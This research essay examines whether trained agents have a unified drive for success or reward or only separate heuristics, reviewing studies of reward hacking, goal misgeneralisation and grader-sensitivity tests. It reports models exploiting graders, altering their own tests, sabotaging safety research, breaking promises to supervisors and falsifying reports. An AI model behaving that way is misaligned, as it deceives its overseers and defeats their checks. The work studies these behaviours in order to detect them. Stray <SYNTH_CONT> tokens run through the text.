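Neither answer settles whether an agent has a single goal. If its heuristics are all useful in every environment, it may be fair to call them a single general capability. But Spearman's general factor is an ability to do well on tests, and a person can have that ability without caring about the results.

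### Similar training results, different behaviour elsewhere

Unwanted behaviours can change together, as capabilities can. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. The models also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt presented the exploits as acceptable, the models still learned to use them but did not begin to misbehave more widely.

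*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt described flaws in the grader. As a control, they trained other models in the same environment with the flaws fixed. They averaged ten measures of misaligned behaviour, including whether a model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

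Misalignment rose at about the time the models learned to exploit the grader. When the prompt presented exploiting the grader as acceptable, the models still learned to do it but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned it. The rise was small, however. One of the ten measures comes from a type of test that critics consider unrealistic, and without it the average rose from 0.265 in the original model to 0.298 in the exploiting ones. The experiment also covered only one model and one environment.

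Jose and Stastny found a larger difference in a second comparison. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploiting graders as useful and well-intentioned. When questioned, these models spoke more favourably of exploits, even if someone argued against exploiting. After they learned to exploit the grader, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Both groups were exploiting the grader in nearly every attempt by the end, so their final success rates did not reveal the difference.

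The documents had already raised misalignment on the criticised measure before any reinforcement learning. When that measure is excluded, reinforcement learning still raised the average much more in models given the documents, from 0.298 to 0.432, than in the other models.

Jose and Stastny suspect that ordinary training text had already taught the model to associate exploiting graders with bad behaviour in general, and that the documents strengthened this association instead of breaking it. They had more success creating a new association, by training the model on another set of documents that linked exploiting graders with judging actions only by their consequences. After this model learned to exploit the grader, it gave consequentialist reasons more often when answering ethical questions. The original model showed no such change after the same reinforcement learning.

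An association between traits is therefore another possible common cause. It can change a model's behaviour in many situations at once without any new skill or drive to succeed. These experiments show that models with much the same success in training can behave differently elsewhere. They don't show which models had a drive to succeed, because the misalignment tests weren't designed to measure it.

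Other teams have had trouble reproducing the effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained several open models, which reliably learned to exploit graders but showed misaligned behaviour only on some tests. One of their seven-billion-parameter Olmo models misbehaved at a rate of 18% on the test about framing a colleague and no more than 3% on the other three.

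The model learned to exploit the grader under all six versions of the training prompt, and fastest under those that encouraged it. Reframing the prompt gave no clear benefit, and on two of the tests, models trained with reframed prompts had the highest rates of misaligned behaviour. This was a weaker test of reframing than Jose and Stastny's because it used a single run for each prompt and penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. Golechha and colleagues later suspected that this penalty reduces misalignment.

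Even where reframing works, it may leave some misalignment that ordinary tests don't trigger. The 2026 paper *Conditional misalignment* warns that common interventions can hide misalignment until a particular context brings it out.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models on varied programming environments with exploitable graders and found almost no wider misalignment. The models learned to exploit the graders and went on to do the same in some new environments. But they did well mainly where the new task resembled the training tasks or the scoring was obvious. Elsewhere they often tried one idea and stopped.

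Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever there was a score to exploit. Because the gains were uneven, they conclude that the models had learned a set of strategies and perhaps a slight preference for using them. They acknowledge that some of the unevenness could come from a lack of skill, or from a small penalty on long responses that discouraged exploration.

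The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) interprets the wider literature differently. It describes local exploits developing into "portable proxy optimization", in which a model pursues the measured score across tasks, even as its exploits change. Some of its evidence comes from models that learned from low-stakes examples and then found new exploits in new environments. Yudelson and Ivanov's models did too, so the disagreement is mostly about how consistently a model must find new exploits before a general drive becomes the better explanation.

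### Narrowing down the common cause

A shared capability, an association or a change of settings can each produce a simultaneous jump, so the jump alone should only slightly raise the developer's estimate that the agent has a unified drive. Suppose a jump in at least fifteen environments is 40% likely with a unified drive and 30% likely without one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, which raises the developer's estimate from 20% to 25%. Better evidence requires controls that make such a jump less likely without a unified drive.

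Causes outside the agent are the easiest to check. The developer can test checkpoints from before and after the jump with the same grader and software, to rule out a change in either. If the rise remains, the developer can return to a checkpoint from just before the jump and continue training in two branches that differ in one respect, as Li and colleagues did. If the jump appears only in the branch where the learning rate or data mixture changes, that change helped to cause it.

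A control run also shows how much would have changed anyway. Golechha and colleagues trained some models with the exploits disabled, and one of these became slightly more misaligned without learning any exploits. It was therefore less clear how much of the rise in misalignment in the matching model that did use exploits came from the exploits.

To test for a shared capability, the developer can add environments that don't require it. If better tool use caused the jump, the agent shouldn't suddenly improve at questions it can answer in plain text. The developer can also give an earlier checkpoint the missing capability, such as by adding a program that repairs badly formatted tool calls. If that checkpoint then does about as well as the later one, tool use is enough to explain the jump. If it doesn't, another capability, such as longer planning, could still explain it.

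It also helps to compare what an agent does when asked with what it does unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* makes this comparison on programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. After training on some exploits, Qwen models used unfamiliar ones more often only when prompted to, while GPT-OSS models did so even without being prompted to. Apparently, both had gained a transferable skill, and the GPT-OSS models had also become more inclined to use it. Even an unprompted inclination could be a habit triggered by certain cues, so the developer would still need conflict tests, in which following the familiar cue means failing the task.

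## Which behaviour in held-out environments would separate the two hypotheses?

In training, the familiar cues and the success condition usually favour the same action, so an agent that follows either one gets the same score. A developer can run a conflict test in a held-out environment where the cues favour one action and the success condition requires another. The developer can also block the agent's usual route, compare when its behaviour changes in different environments, and check whether its choices are consistent.

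### A conflict test in CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a well-known conflict test on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, which made it hard to succeed by memorising routes.

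The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers called this outcome goal misgeneralisation and counted it separately from capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent would hit if the coins were invisible. Their agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that, which might suggest a slight interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, offers another explanation for a standard agent's small advantage of 3.63%, which is that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and an agent that survives longer passes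 more coins.

The coin test doesn't show whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

This is weaker evidence against a unified success drive than it may seem, because every training level equally rewarded going right and getting the coin, and the agent had no instructions. An agent trying to work out what counts as success could reasonably have settled on reaching the end. The experiment shows that skilled behaviour doesn't reveal what an agent is pursuing. To test for a success drive, the developer also has to give the agent some way to find out what success is, such as written instructions, a visible test file or a worked example.

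It helps to use several of these environments, because an agent that passes only when the instructions spell out the exception may just have a good heuristic for following instructions.

### Why a change of goal may not show in the training curve

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines this kind of conflict between a true goal, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually is. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal optimally without pursuing the true goal optimally. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

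Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1, and 2% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other 98%. If it switches to pursuing the true goal perfectly, its average score rises by at most two percentage points, so the training curve would hardly move. Such a switch couldn't by itself produce the invented agent's 55-point jump.

Training may never cause the switch if distinguishing levels are too rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds with different proportions of these levels. With ordinary training, the agents kept pursuing the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the grid worlds, and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got much better results by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. Random placement isn't always necessary.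 Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

### Repeating the conflict test at every checkpoint

Testing only the finished agent can't show when its goal changed. Langosco and colleagues plotted reward in the test environment during training for Keys and Chests, another of their games, and it was much lower than in the training environment. But a single reward score depends on both what the agent is pursuing and how well it pursues it, so it can't separate the two.

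A developer can separate these by running the same conflict tests at every checkpoint and sorting the attempts into three groups: those where the agent meets the success condition, those where it competently completes what the cue calls for, and those where it does neither. The first two groups together measure competence. The success share, which is the first group as a fraction of the first two combined, measures how often the agent meets the success condition rather than following the cue when it manages one or the other.

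Suppose the invented agent produced these results:

| Training step | Met the success condition | Followed the cue | Neither | Competence | Success share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3% | 12% | 85% | 15% | 20% |
| 4,500 | 14% | 56% | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| 9,000 | 60% | 15% | 25% | 75% | 80% |

On the training tasks, following the cue and meeting the success condition require the same actions, so the training curve would show only the competence column. The jump between steps 4,000 and 4,500 would be entirely a gain in competence. The agent's goal would have changed later, while the training curve was almost flat.

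The early checkpoints need the most test runs. At 15% competence, only about 15 of 100 attempts provide evidence about the agent's goal, so the 95% margin of error on a success share of 20% is about 20 percentage points. With 400 attempts, it falls to about 10 points. The developer must also keep the conflict tests out of training, since the agent could otherwise learn the exceptions one by one.

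### Blocking the familiar route

Suppose an agent always repairs a spreadsheet by running the same built-in command, and the developer removes the command. If the agent has a success drive, it should look for another way to get a correct spreadsheet. An agent made of separate heuristics is more likely to keep calling the missing command, or to stop. If its heuristics share a capability for planning, it may find a new method, but one that produces the result its heuristics usually lead to. So it is best to also give the agent a task that conflicts with that usual result, for example by asking for a list of the spreadsheet's errors instead of a repair. Finding an ingenious new way to repair the spreadsheet would then count against a success drive.

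Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid one square at a time towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 attempts. But this is a weak test of whether the model can find new means to a goal, because the prompt explained what keys and doors do.

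Removing the need for a familiar means can reveal more than blocking it. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model collected a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. This shows that keys attract the model, but not that it lacks a drive to succeed, because taking the path with the key added no extra steps. The key may still have distracted it a little, since it reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key there and 75.5% in matching grids without one.

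Langosco and colleagues trained an agent from scratch in Keys and Chests, where it earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. If its goal had been to open chests, it would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

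A successful detour is hard to interpret. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to survive in a large simulated landscape with predators and scattered patches of food. The agents explored in loops from their starting point, then travelled more directly between patches they had found. The researchers could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state, which suggests planning. But they warn that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from simpler strategies. An agent heading for food could have planned its route, but it could also be choosing each step from memory or following a simple heuristic.

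Training can also teach a heuristic for detours, such as "if a command fails, try the next one on the list". The developer should therefore block routes in ways the agent has not seen in training, with a different kind of alternative each time. An agent that stops may still have a general goal, because one that wants to do what the developer intended may stop and ask if the removed command looks like a deliberate restriction.

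### Do held-out environments change together?

If one general goal comes to control the agent's behaviour, the success share should rise at about the same time in every held-out environment where the agent has the skill to succeed. If the agent is learning separate heuristics, it should improve first in the environments most like its training tasks and later in the others. A new shared capability would raise competence at the same time in every environment that requires it, but would not change the success share.

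To test this, the developer ranks the held-out environments by similarity to training before looking at any results. The onset in each environment is the first checkpoint at which the success rate passes, say, 50% and stays above it. With six environments, a random order of onsets would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the similarity ranking exactly. If all six onsets fall between the same two checkpoints, the developer can't tell their order and needs checkpoints closer together.

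Existing experiments come close to this test but vary the training data instead of the training time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to 122 different positions in a single maze layout. Agents that had trained with more distinguishing levels found the cheese in more of those positions. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese anywhere in a region near the top-right corner. Agents trained with a larger region did better when tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Both experiments compare finished agents, so neither shows whether a single agent extends its goal outwards gradually or all at once.

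Similarity to training and difficulty are easy to confuse, because the environments least like training are often also the hardest. Arghal and colleagues partly solved this by reflecting, rotating or transposing their grids, or by swapping the start and the goal. These changes alter how a grid looks but not its size, wall density or shortest path length. Their model did about equally well on all of these. A developer could use such changes to make environments less familiar without making them harder.

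Environments also have to be similar to the agent, which may not match the developer's intuition. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In a different set of mazes with different networks, described below, shape usually mattered more than colour. One way to rank environments by similarity is to see which ones an early checkpoint treats alike.

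Even a clear order of onset would be only moderate evidence against a drive, because the habit of pursuing success may transfer more easily between similar environments. A real drive would then also spread from similar environments to less similar ones.

### Consistent choices without a success drive

An agent with one goal should have consistent preferences, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 108 maze agents. The goal in each maze was an object with one of four shapes and one of three colours. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and the other 96 were copies of these that then trained on a second object.

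Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that the agents had never seen. There were 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts with each pair. The researchers gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

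This is a strict form of consistency. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, it must choose the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time. That figure comes from a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some trained with a distracting object in the maze, and excludes pairs where the agent had almost no preference.

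This consistency is notable because nothing in training required it. But it doesn't show a success drive, because the mazes gave the agents no sign of which object counted as success. The agents preferred objects with whichever features of the training goals their networks had learned most easily. Shape usually influenced them more than colour. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least.

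Old goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue things and diamonds long after they stopped earning reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. These old preferences were hard to see in the training curves. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, and in some runs it didn't drop at all, because the agent already favoured a feature of the new goal.

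Brown and Young could predict most of this from the training history alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. They describe each agent by ten hidden numbers, $w$, although the real network has 4.8 million parameters. An object with features $\phi$ has the value

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the matrix $S$, which is the same for every agent, records how easily the networks learn each feature and how far they confuse one feature with another. The method then simulates training by changing $w$ in small steps. The direction of each step is

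$$(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

Here $\phi$ describes the training goal, $p$ is the modelled chance of reaching it when it is the only object, and $\tau$ is a constant that keeps the value from exceeding $1/\tau$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope from the earlier equation for learning from reward.

Each step also changes the value of every other object with similar features. With Brown and Young's fitted matrix and $w$ starting at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25%. Later training stops changing $w$ once the new goal is valuable enough, so much of the old value remains.

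The method predicted the preferred object in about 88% of cases by one measure and 79% by another that ignores attempts that reached neither object. A version that used only the latest goal scored 77% and 72%. A few numbers attached to colours and shapes can therefore account for most of the agents' consistent choices, without assuming that the agents are disposed to work out what success requires. Brown and Young used one kind of network and trained each agent only once, so other agents may generalise differently.

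To make consistency more informative, the developer can vary the success condition. Suppose the instructions say which of two objects counts as success. The choices can then be modelled as

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (V_A - V_B) + \beta\,(G_A - G_B)$$

where $G$ is 1 for the object that counts as success and 0 for the other. The number $\beta$ measures how much the success condition matters to the agent beyond its fixed preferences. Suppose the agent's preference for crosses over rings is worth 1.5 points. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses the ring 18% of the time whatever the instructions say. If $\beta$ is 4, it chooses the ring 92% of the time when the ring counts as success and less than 1% of the time when the cross does. A unified drive predicts a high $\beta$ in nearly all held-out environments. A shared capability, such as better navigation, would help the agent reach the object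 it already prefers.

The predictions for all four tests are:

| Test | Unified drive | Separate heuristics | Heuristics with a shared capability | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between cue and success | Meets the success condition whatever the cue | Follows the cue | Follows the cue more competently | The agent can't tell what counts as success, or meets the condition by accident |
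| Blocked route | Finds a new way to succeed, and drops means that no longer help | Repeats the blocked action or stops | Finds a new way to the usual end | Training taught the detour, or the agent took the block as an order to stop |
| Order of onset | Success share rises everywhere at about the same time | Improvement comes first in the most similar environments | Competence rises together but success share doesn't | Similar environments are often easier, and a drive may spread unevenly |
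| Consistency of choices | Choices are consistent and reverse when the success condition does | Choices follow features of the objects, sometimes consistently | The same preferences, with fewer mistakes | Fixed preferences for features can look like a single goal |

### Lack of ability or lack of motivation

All four tests assume that the agent could succeed if it tried. The simplest check is to tell it which outcome to produce and measure how often it does so. Suppose an agent meets the success condition in 15% of conflict tests and follows the cue in 45%, so success makes up 25% of the tests in which it does either. When instructed, it meets the success condition 30% of the time and follows the cue 90% of the time. Dividing each conflict-test rate by the matching instructed rate gives 50% for both outcomes. So the agent was probably trying to succeed in half of the conflict tests, and often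 failed because success was harder.

Explicit requests add cues of their own, so a second estimate of ability is useful. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) provides one by using subtasks to measure the skills that a larger task needs. It then measures how fully a model uses those skills when it has to combine them. The paper defines goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and reports that most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed. But combining skills can itself be a skill, so a shortfall on the whole task doesn't always mean a lack of motivation.

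A third estimate comes from a comparison agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some agents only on distinguishing levels. Some of their test levels were impossible, so these agents' scores showed how high a score to expect from the others. If the comparison agent also fails a conflict test, the tested agent's failure is only weak evidence about its goals.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a statistical method on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. They compared how likely each path would be if it came from an agent heading for some square with how likely it would be if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. The method gave efficient paths to the wrong place a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths to the right place. Mostly random paths got 7%. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence.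 It can't identify a drive to succeed, because it classes an agent that always heads for the top-right corner as goal-directed, just like one that works out where the goal is. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

### What a mixed agent would look like

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a mixed agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent reached a fork and had to choose between the two, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice was partly predictable from the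 layout.

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after the researchers had accounted for the walking distance. An agent that simply wanted the cheese would have no use for the straight-line distance once it knew the walking distance. The cheese seems to have attracted this agent more when it was visibly close, which is how a heuristic tied to a cue would behave.

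An average can hide this kind of mixture. If the invented agent pursues success in its twelve coding environments and follows cues in the other eight, its average success share is 60%. An agent that pursues success in a random 60% of its attempts in every environment has the same average. Ten completed conflict tests per environment would distinguish the two agents. The first would follow the cue in all ten tests in each of those eight environments, while the second would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any given environment.

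The agent with the coding drive would also get mixed results on the other tests. It would find new routes in coding tasks but not in travel bookings. Its success share would rise at the same time across held-out coding environments and stay low elsewhere, and $\beta$ would be high in the coding environments and near zero in the others. If the developer held out only coding environments, this agent would look unified.

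If an agent had a drive that overrode its heuristics only in unfamiliar situations, it would fail conflict tests that closely resemble its training tasks and pass ones that look unfamiliar, as long as it had the skill. Accumulated heuristics alone would not produce this improvement, so the developer should include conflict tests at both extremes of familiarity.

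## Which interventions would separate them, and how do the results combine?

A conflict test changes the task but not the agent. A developer can also change something inside the agent, such as a belief, and then give it the same task. If the agent now behaves differently, its behaviour depended on whatever the developer changed.

### Changing what the agent believes about its grader

An agent that wants a high score and one that wants to do what its developer intended should start to act differently once they believe that the grader and the developer want different things. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, published a way to measure reward-seeking that relies on this difference. It has four steps:

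1. The researchers pick a harmless choice of coding style. One example is whether a Python program builds a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or step by step in a for-loop.
2. A language model writes thousands of documents set in an invented world, such as research papers, memos and news articles. In this world, OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
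3. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on these documents and another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with prompts that don't mention the preferences. The researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

If $R_1$ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and $R_2$ is the rate when the users do, the measure is

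$$\text{grader gap} = R_1 - R_2$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that always wrote in the same style would have a gap of zero.

The documents describe only what each party prefers. If they also described AI systems that obeyed the grader, a copy might imitate those systems without caring about the grader. Each party gets about 4,600 documents and ten million tokens, so the training data covers both equally.

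An earlier version of the method with only one party failed. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law preferred comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership agreed with European law and began to write comprehensions, so the change didn't show whose preferences it was following. When two parties want opposite things, the model can satisfy only one of them.

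To average over different styles and tasks, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

This gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A difference between 97% and 99% counts for 1.1, while one between 50% and 52% counts for only 0.08.

To check the method against known answers, the researchers then trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it found a slight preference for the grader over the users even in the version trained to please the users. The original model had already leaned towards the grader, and the training had moved it towards the users on all four sets. A change in the gap between two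 parties is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

### How o3 and two exploiting models responded

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before any safety training. They used three style choices and four parties, one of which was a fictional European law that they expected the model to care little about. This required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets placed the code in a scenario with an ethical or safety conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the code's style.

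On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more obedient to anyone whose preferences it had read about.

The growth was uneven across tasks. On the short Python problems, the researchers' statistical model put the probability that the gap had grown above 99% for every rival. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability was close to 100% when the rival was European law but only 17% when it was the users. A drive that had taken over on every task should have produced more even growth, although the copies may have recalled the documents less often on some tasks. Four checkpoints are also too few to tell whether the growth was sudden.

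In another experiment, the documents were about honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that it could complete only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the access rights it needed, it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

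| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to make it keep the promise most of the time. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model would suffer consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

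Another experiment tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to alter the tests that were supposed to check their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can exploit graders through a narrow rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about what earns reward. Such a rule gives the model no reason to prefer the grader's coding style.

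On the short Python problems, the exploiting version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's style. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The other two styles showed the same trend. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the training had apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general, at least when they write code.

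### What the belief test leaves open

Sensitivity to the grader doesn't show why a model seeks its approval. A model might seek approval for its own sake or only to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and both kinds of model would side with the grader in these tests.

A developer could try to tell whether a model wants high scores as a means or for their own sake by using a further set of documents, which describe a grader whose scores are recorded but never used to train, select or restrict a model. A model that wants high scores as a means should stop caring about that grader, while one that wants the scores themselves should still try to please it. But a model that wants to be reinforced, and not just to get a high number, would also stop caring. Continued obedience to the grader would therefore be more informative than indifference, provided the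 model believed the documents.

The test also covers only part of the hypothesis of a unified success drive, because such a drive can aim at what the developer intended. An agent with that kind of drive would follow the developer's intent when it conflicts with the grader, so a small grader gap is poor evidence that an agent is made of heuristics.

Another explanation is that the late o3 checkpoint may just have been better at recalling the documents. It mentioned the preferences more often than the early checkpoint, even when its reasoning was no longer. Among the longest responses to the ten scenario tasks, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11% between the two checkpoints. When Højmark and colleagues kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But this filter left very few of the early checkpoint's responses, at most 1.1% on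 each scenario task.

The grader may also come to mind more naturally during coding than users or company leaders do. The researchers suggest pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding, but they haven't done so. Their evidence of growth comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

A developer who found no gap in a new model couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably.

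### Training a behaviour away in one environment

Suppose the hypothetical agent searches for the grader's hidden tests in 60% of its attempts in every environment. The developer penalises this in one coding environment until the rate there falls to 5%, then measures the rate in the others. If one drive for reward produces all the searching, and the penalty weakens that drive, the rate should fall nearly everywhere. If the agent has a separate habit for each environment, the rate should fall only in environments with cues similar to those in the penalised one.

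The developer should also measure success on ordinary tasks. If the agent becomes worse at finding files of any kind, the training has damaged a shared capability, and the decline in searching is little evidence about the agent's goals.

A reward-seeker could look like a collection of habits in this test, because it might learn only that searching is no longer rewarded in the treated environment and keep searching elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility for safety training in general, saying that such training may change a model's beliefs about what graders reward without changing its preferences. An agent with separate habits could also look like a reward-seeker, because it might learn a broad new rule against opening test files.

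Researchers can therefore check whether the agent finds a substitute. If it stops searching for the tests but starts looking for another flaw in the same grader, the drive probably remains. If it searches less everywhere and no substitute appears, a weakened drive is a better explanation, although a broad rule against exploits would produce the same result.

The closest experiments involve exploits that spread from one kind of task to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Separate heuristics, each tied to its own cues, would not easily explain these results.

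The same experiments also tested whether a detector trained on one kind of exploit could recognise another. Its score is the chance that it ranks an exploiting response above an honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Between sycophancy and padding answers to make them longer, it scored 0.75 to 0.77. Between gaming code and either of the other two, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Training against one kind of exploit carried over to the others in the same uneven pattern. This is more transfer than we would expect from separate habits, but less than we would expect from a single drive behind all three.

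A developer can also try to collect a behaviour in one removable part of the network as the agent learns it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses an adapter for this. In one of its toy environments, a small language model earned 1 point for a correct answer and, on some prompts, another 0.1 for each word such as "indeed" or "exactly". What the adapter learned sometimes generalised to other kinds of exploit in other environments. If a single drive lay behind every exploit, and the adapter had captured that drive rather than just one way of acting on it, this should have happened consistently.

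### Altering an internal representation

A pattern of activity inside a network can carry information, such as where an object is or whether a grader is present. Researchers call such a pattern a representation, and they can often strengthen, weaken or replace it while the network runs. If an agent has a unified success drive, it needs some representation of what counts as success in the current environment. Weakening that representation should disrupt the agent's behaviour in nearly every environment.

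Replacing the representation is a better test than weakening it, because performance would also fall everywhere if the weakening damaged a shared capability. Suppose the developer replaces "repair the spreadsheet" with "list its errors" inside the agent without changing its instructions. An agent with a success drive should use its existing skills to produce the list. An agent with heuristics and a shared capability for planning has no common target to replace, so the change should affect at most a few environments.

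A preliminary study looked for such a target in a toy agent. The agent was a network with about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It earned rewards for many achievements that involved fighting, gathering materials and making tools. Skills such as navigation were useful for most of them, so a general planner that could aim at different goals would have been an advantage.

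The researcher first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the agent's next achievement, item or destination from its internal activity. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations. The agent's next move could therefore be predictable even if the agent didn't represent a goal. When the researcher used the probes' results to alter the agent's internal activity, the agent didn't pursue a different goal.

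In a second approach, the researcher trained copies of the agent, each on a single reward, such as killing cows or making torches, and penalised large changes to the parameters. The researcher then copied the parameters that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million parameters was enough for the original to do as well as the trained copy. When the researcher copied in parameters for two goals at once, the agent usually pursued both.

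The goals were therefore partly retargetable, but each one had its own set of parameters. The researcher interpreted them as goal-specific reflexes and found no general planner that could aim at an arbitrary goal. A transplant for gathering coal, for example, may just strengthen the heuristics that already lead the agent to coal. The study was small, and its results on this point were inconclusive because linear probes can miss nonlinear representations. The agent also never had to work out a new success condition from instructions, so training did little to encourage a general target.

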